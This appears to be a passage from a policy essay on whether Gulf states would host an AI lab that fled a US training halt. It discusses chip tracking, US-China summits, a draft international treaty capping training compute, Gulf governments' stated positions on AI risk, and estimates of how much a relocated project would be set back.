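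The UAE has also offered a tool that could help enforce a halt. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026 it proposed a system, built on G42's compliance software, for checking where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact* reports that the system would track use cryptographically instead of relying on periodic audits. If Abu Dhabi gave its partners access to such records for its own data centres, it would find it hard to hide a project there.

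But the United States has also asked Gulf governments to favour light regulation. At the June summit the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain joined about 30 other countries in a statement that puts pro-growth policies ahead of strict AI rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In September all G20 members, including Saudi Arabia, endorsed principles that advise against new regulators just for AI, as Forkast reports. If the United States then ordered a halt, a Gulf ruler could answer that he was following the policy the United States had asked him to support.

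### A halt that China joins

The United States and China are far from agreeing on a halt. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an understanding about major military decisions, but neither side has explained how it would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but other outlets do not appear to have confirmed it.

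Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a much stricter agreement in case the two governments change their minds. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ used as a yardstick for Gulf chips. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations.

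A state that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. If it pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means. Each member would have to assist reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not impede them. China could not protect a Gulf host without breaking the agreement, and neither could France or South Korea if they had joined. Russia might offer diplomatic support, but it makes no AI chips that could replace Nvidia's or Huawei's. A Gulf ruler would also know that disruption could include physical attack, because neighbouring states have already lost data centres to Iranian drones.

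The project could still hide on a small scale. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about 4,000 Blackwells, but are unsure about one a tenth that size. A hidden cluster of 400 Blackwells would take three days to reach the draft's limit for retraining an existing model, a month to reach its limit for new models, and almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A secret team could therefore break the agreement easily, but it could not train a leading model without much better methods.

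*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips negotiate an international agreement. Countries that joined later could get technical help, and those that refused would lose access to the best hardware. No Gulf state makes advanced chips, so all three would probably have to accept terms that others had written.

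Gulf rulers might resent an agreement that left the United States and China ahead, especially in Saudi Arabia, which spent years rejecting American limits on its nuclear programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would apply the same training limits to every member, but the United States and China would start with most of the chips and the best existing models, and would run the council that governs the agreement. Even so, a Gulf ruler could not easily dismiss a halt as a way to protect American companies if China had accepted it too. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, so a ruler could seek a reward for joining the agreement. That would probably be worth more than a reward for turning away one team.

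### What Gulf governments have said about the danger

Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not Qatar, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, at a British summit in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul six months later, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute joined other AI developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. G42's safety framework, published in 2025, requires it to pause developing any model it cannot secure well enough. An Emirati ruler who wanted to refuse a fleeing project could cite that rule.

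Their other statements mostly favour development. In November 2023 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the Middle East had fallen behind after banning the printing press for 200 years. Someone who draws that lesson would need strong evidence before supporting a halt. In February 2026 the UAE was one of 86 countries to endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which The National (2026) describes as a commitment to cooperate on AI and share its benefits. Saudi Arabia endorsed it too, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), whose text refers to "voluntary and non-binding" guidelines. Saudi Arabia also planned to join a dialogue in Geneva that July on governing AI, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reported.

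No Gulf government appears to have called for a pause or named a kind of AI that nobody should build. The United States has given them little reason to. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation at the New Delhi summit, said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI".

### Waiting for the halt to end

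If American politicians were still fighting over a halt, a Gulf ruler might decide to wait for its reversal. Waiting has worked before. Biden's January 2025 export rule would have limited chip sales to the Gulf, among other places, but the Trump administration dropped it after four months, and the large chip deals followed. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

An expected reversal also makes punishment less frightening, because the next president might restore what this one had taken away. But it makes the project less valuable too. Once American companies could train again, they could quickly match the computing it had done. If the project used 35,000 Blackwell chips for two years, an American site with 321,000 chips, which draws about a gigawatt, would need

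*730 days × 35,000 ÷ 321,000 = about 80 days*

to do the same amount. Even if the project had 100,000 chips, the American site would catch up in under eight months. The project would keep its discoveries, but unless one of them was decisive, the host would have risked its relationship with the United States for a short-lived lead.

A ruler who expected the halt to end soon would usually do better to keep the team available without letting it train models. He could offer the researchers university posts and permitted work, and decide later. If Congress had passed the halt, the researchers would have their own reason to be cautious, because repealing an American criminal law does not normally cancel charges for breaking it while it was in force. They might still need a pardon after the halt ended.

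Waiting makes the most sense under a court order or an executive order, which could end within months. It makes much less sense under an agreement with China, because each government would know that if it resumed training, the other would too, restarting the race.

### Does flight make a halt pointless?

Opponents of a national halt argue that the work would continue elsewhere. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, said in 2026 that the Sanders-Casar ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks. Scher and colleagues support a halt but agree that it must cover every country. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt worldwide, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

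These estimates mainly concern rivals that already have their own researchers and chips. A project that fled to the Gulf would have to leave most of its hardware behind, and few other places have enough to replace it. Moving from 321,000 chips to 35,000 would cut its computing power about ninefold. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, the move would set the project back about two years. With the 70,000 chips that Abu Dhabi's finished buildings could hold, the setback would be about 17 months. The delay might be longer, because a halt would also slow the research that produces better methods.

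Two years would matter a great deal if people used them to make AI safer or to negotiate with China, but not much if the halt was meant to last for decades. The shortage of chips also does less to stop a team from running a dangerous model it has already trained than from training a new one.

The shortage will also ease as the Gulf builds. A finished 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would have about five times the capacity of the American site in this comparison, so a team that moved there might lose no computing power. A US government that expected to order a halt one day would have reason to limit chip sales to the region first, or to insist on keeping control of the machines. In November 2026 the Trump administration instead agreed to authorise up to 300,000 more chips for Qatar.
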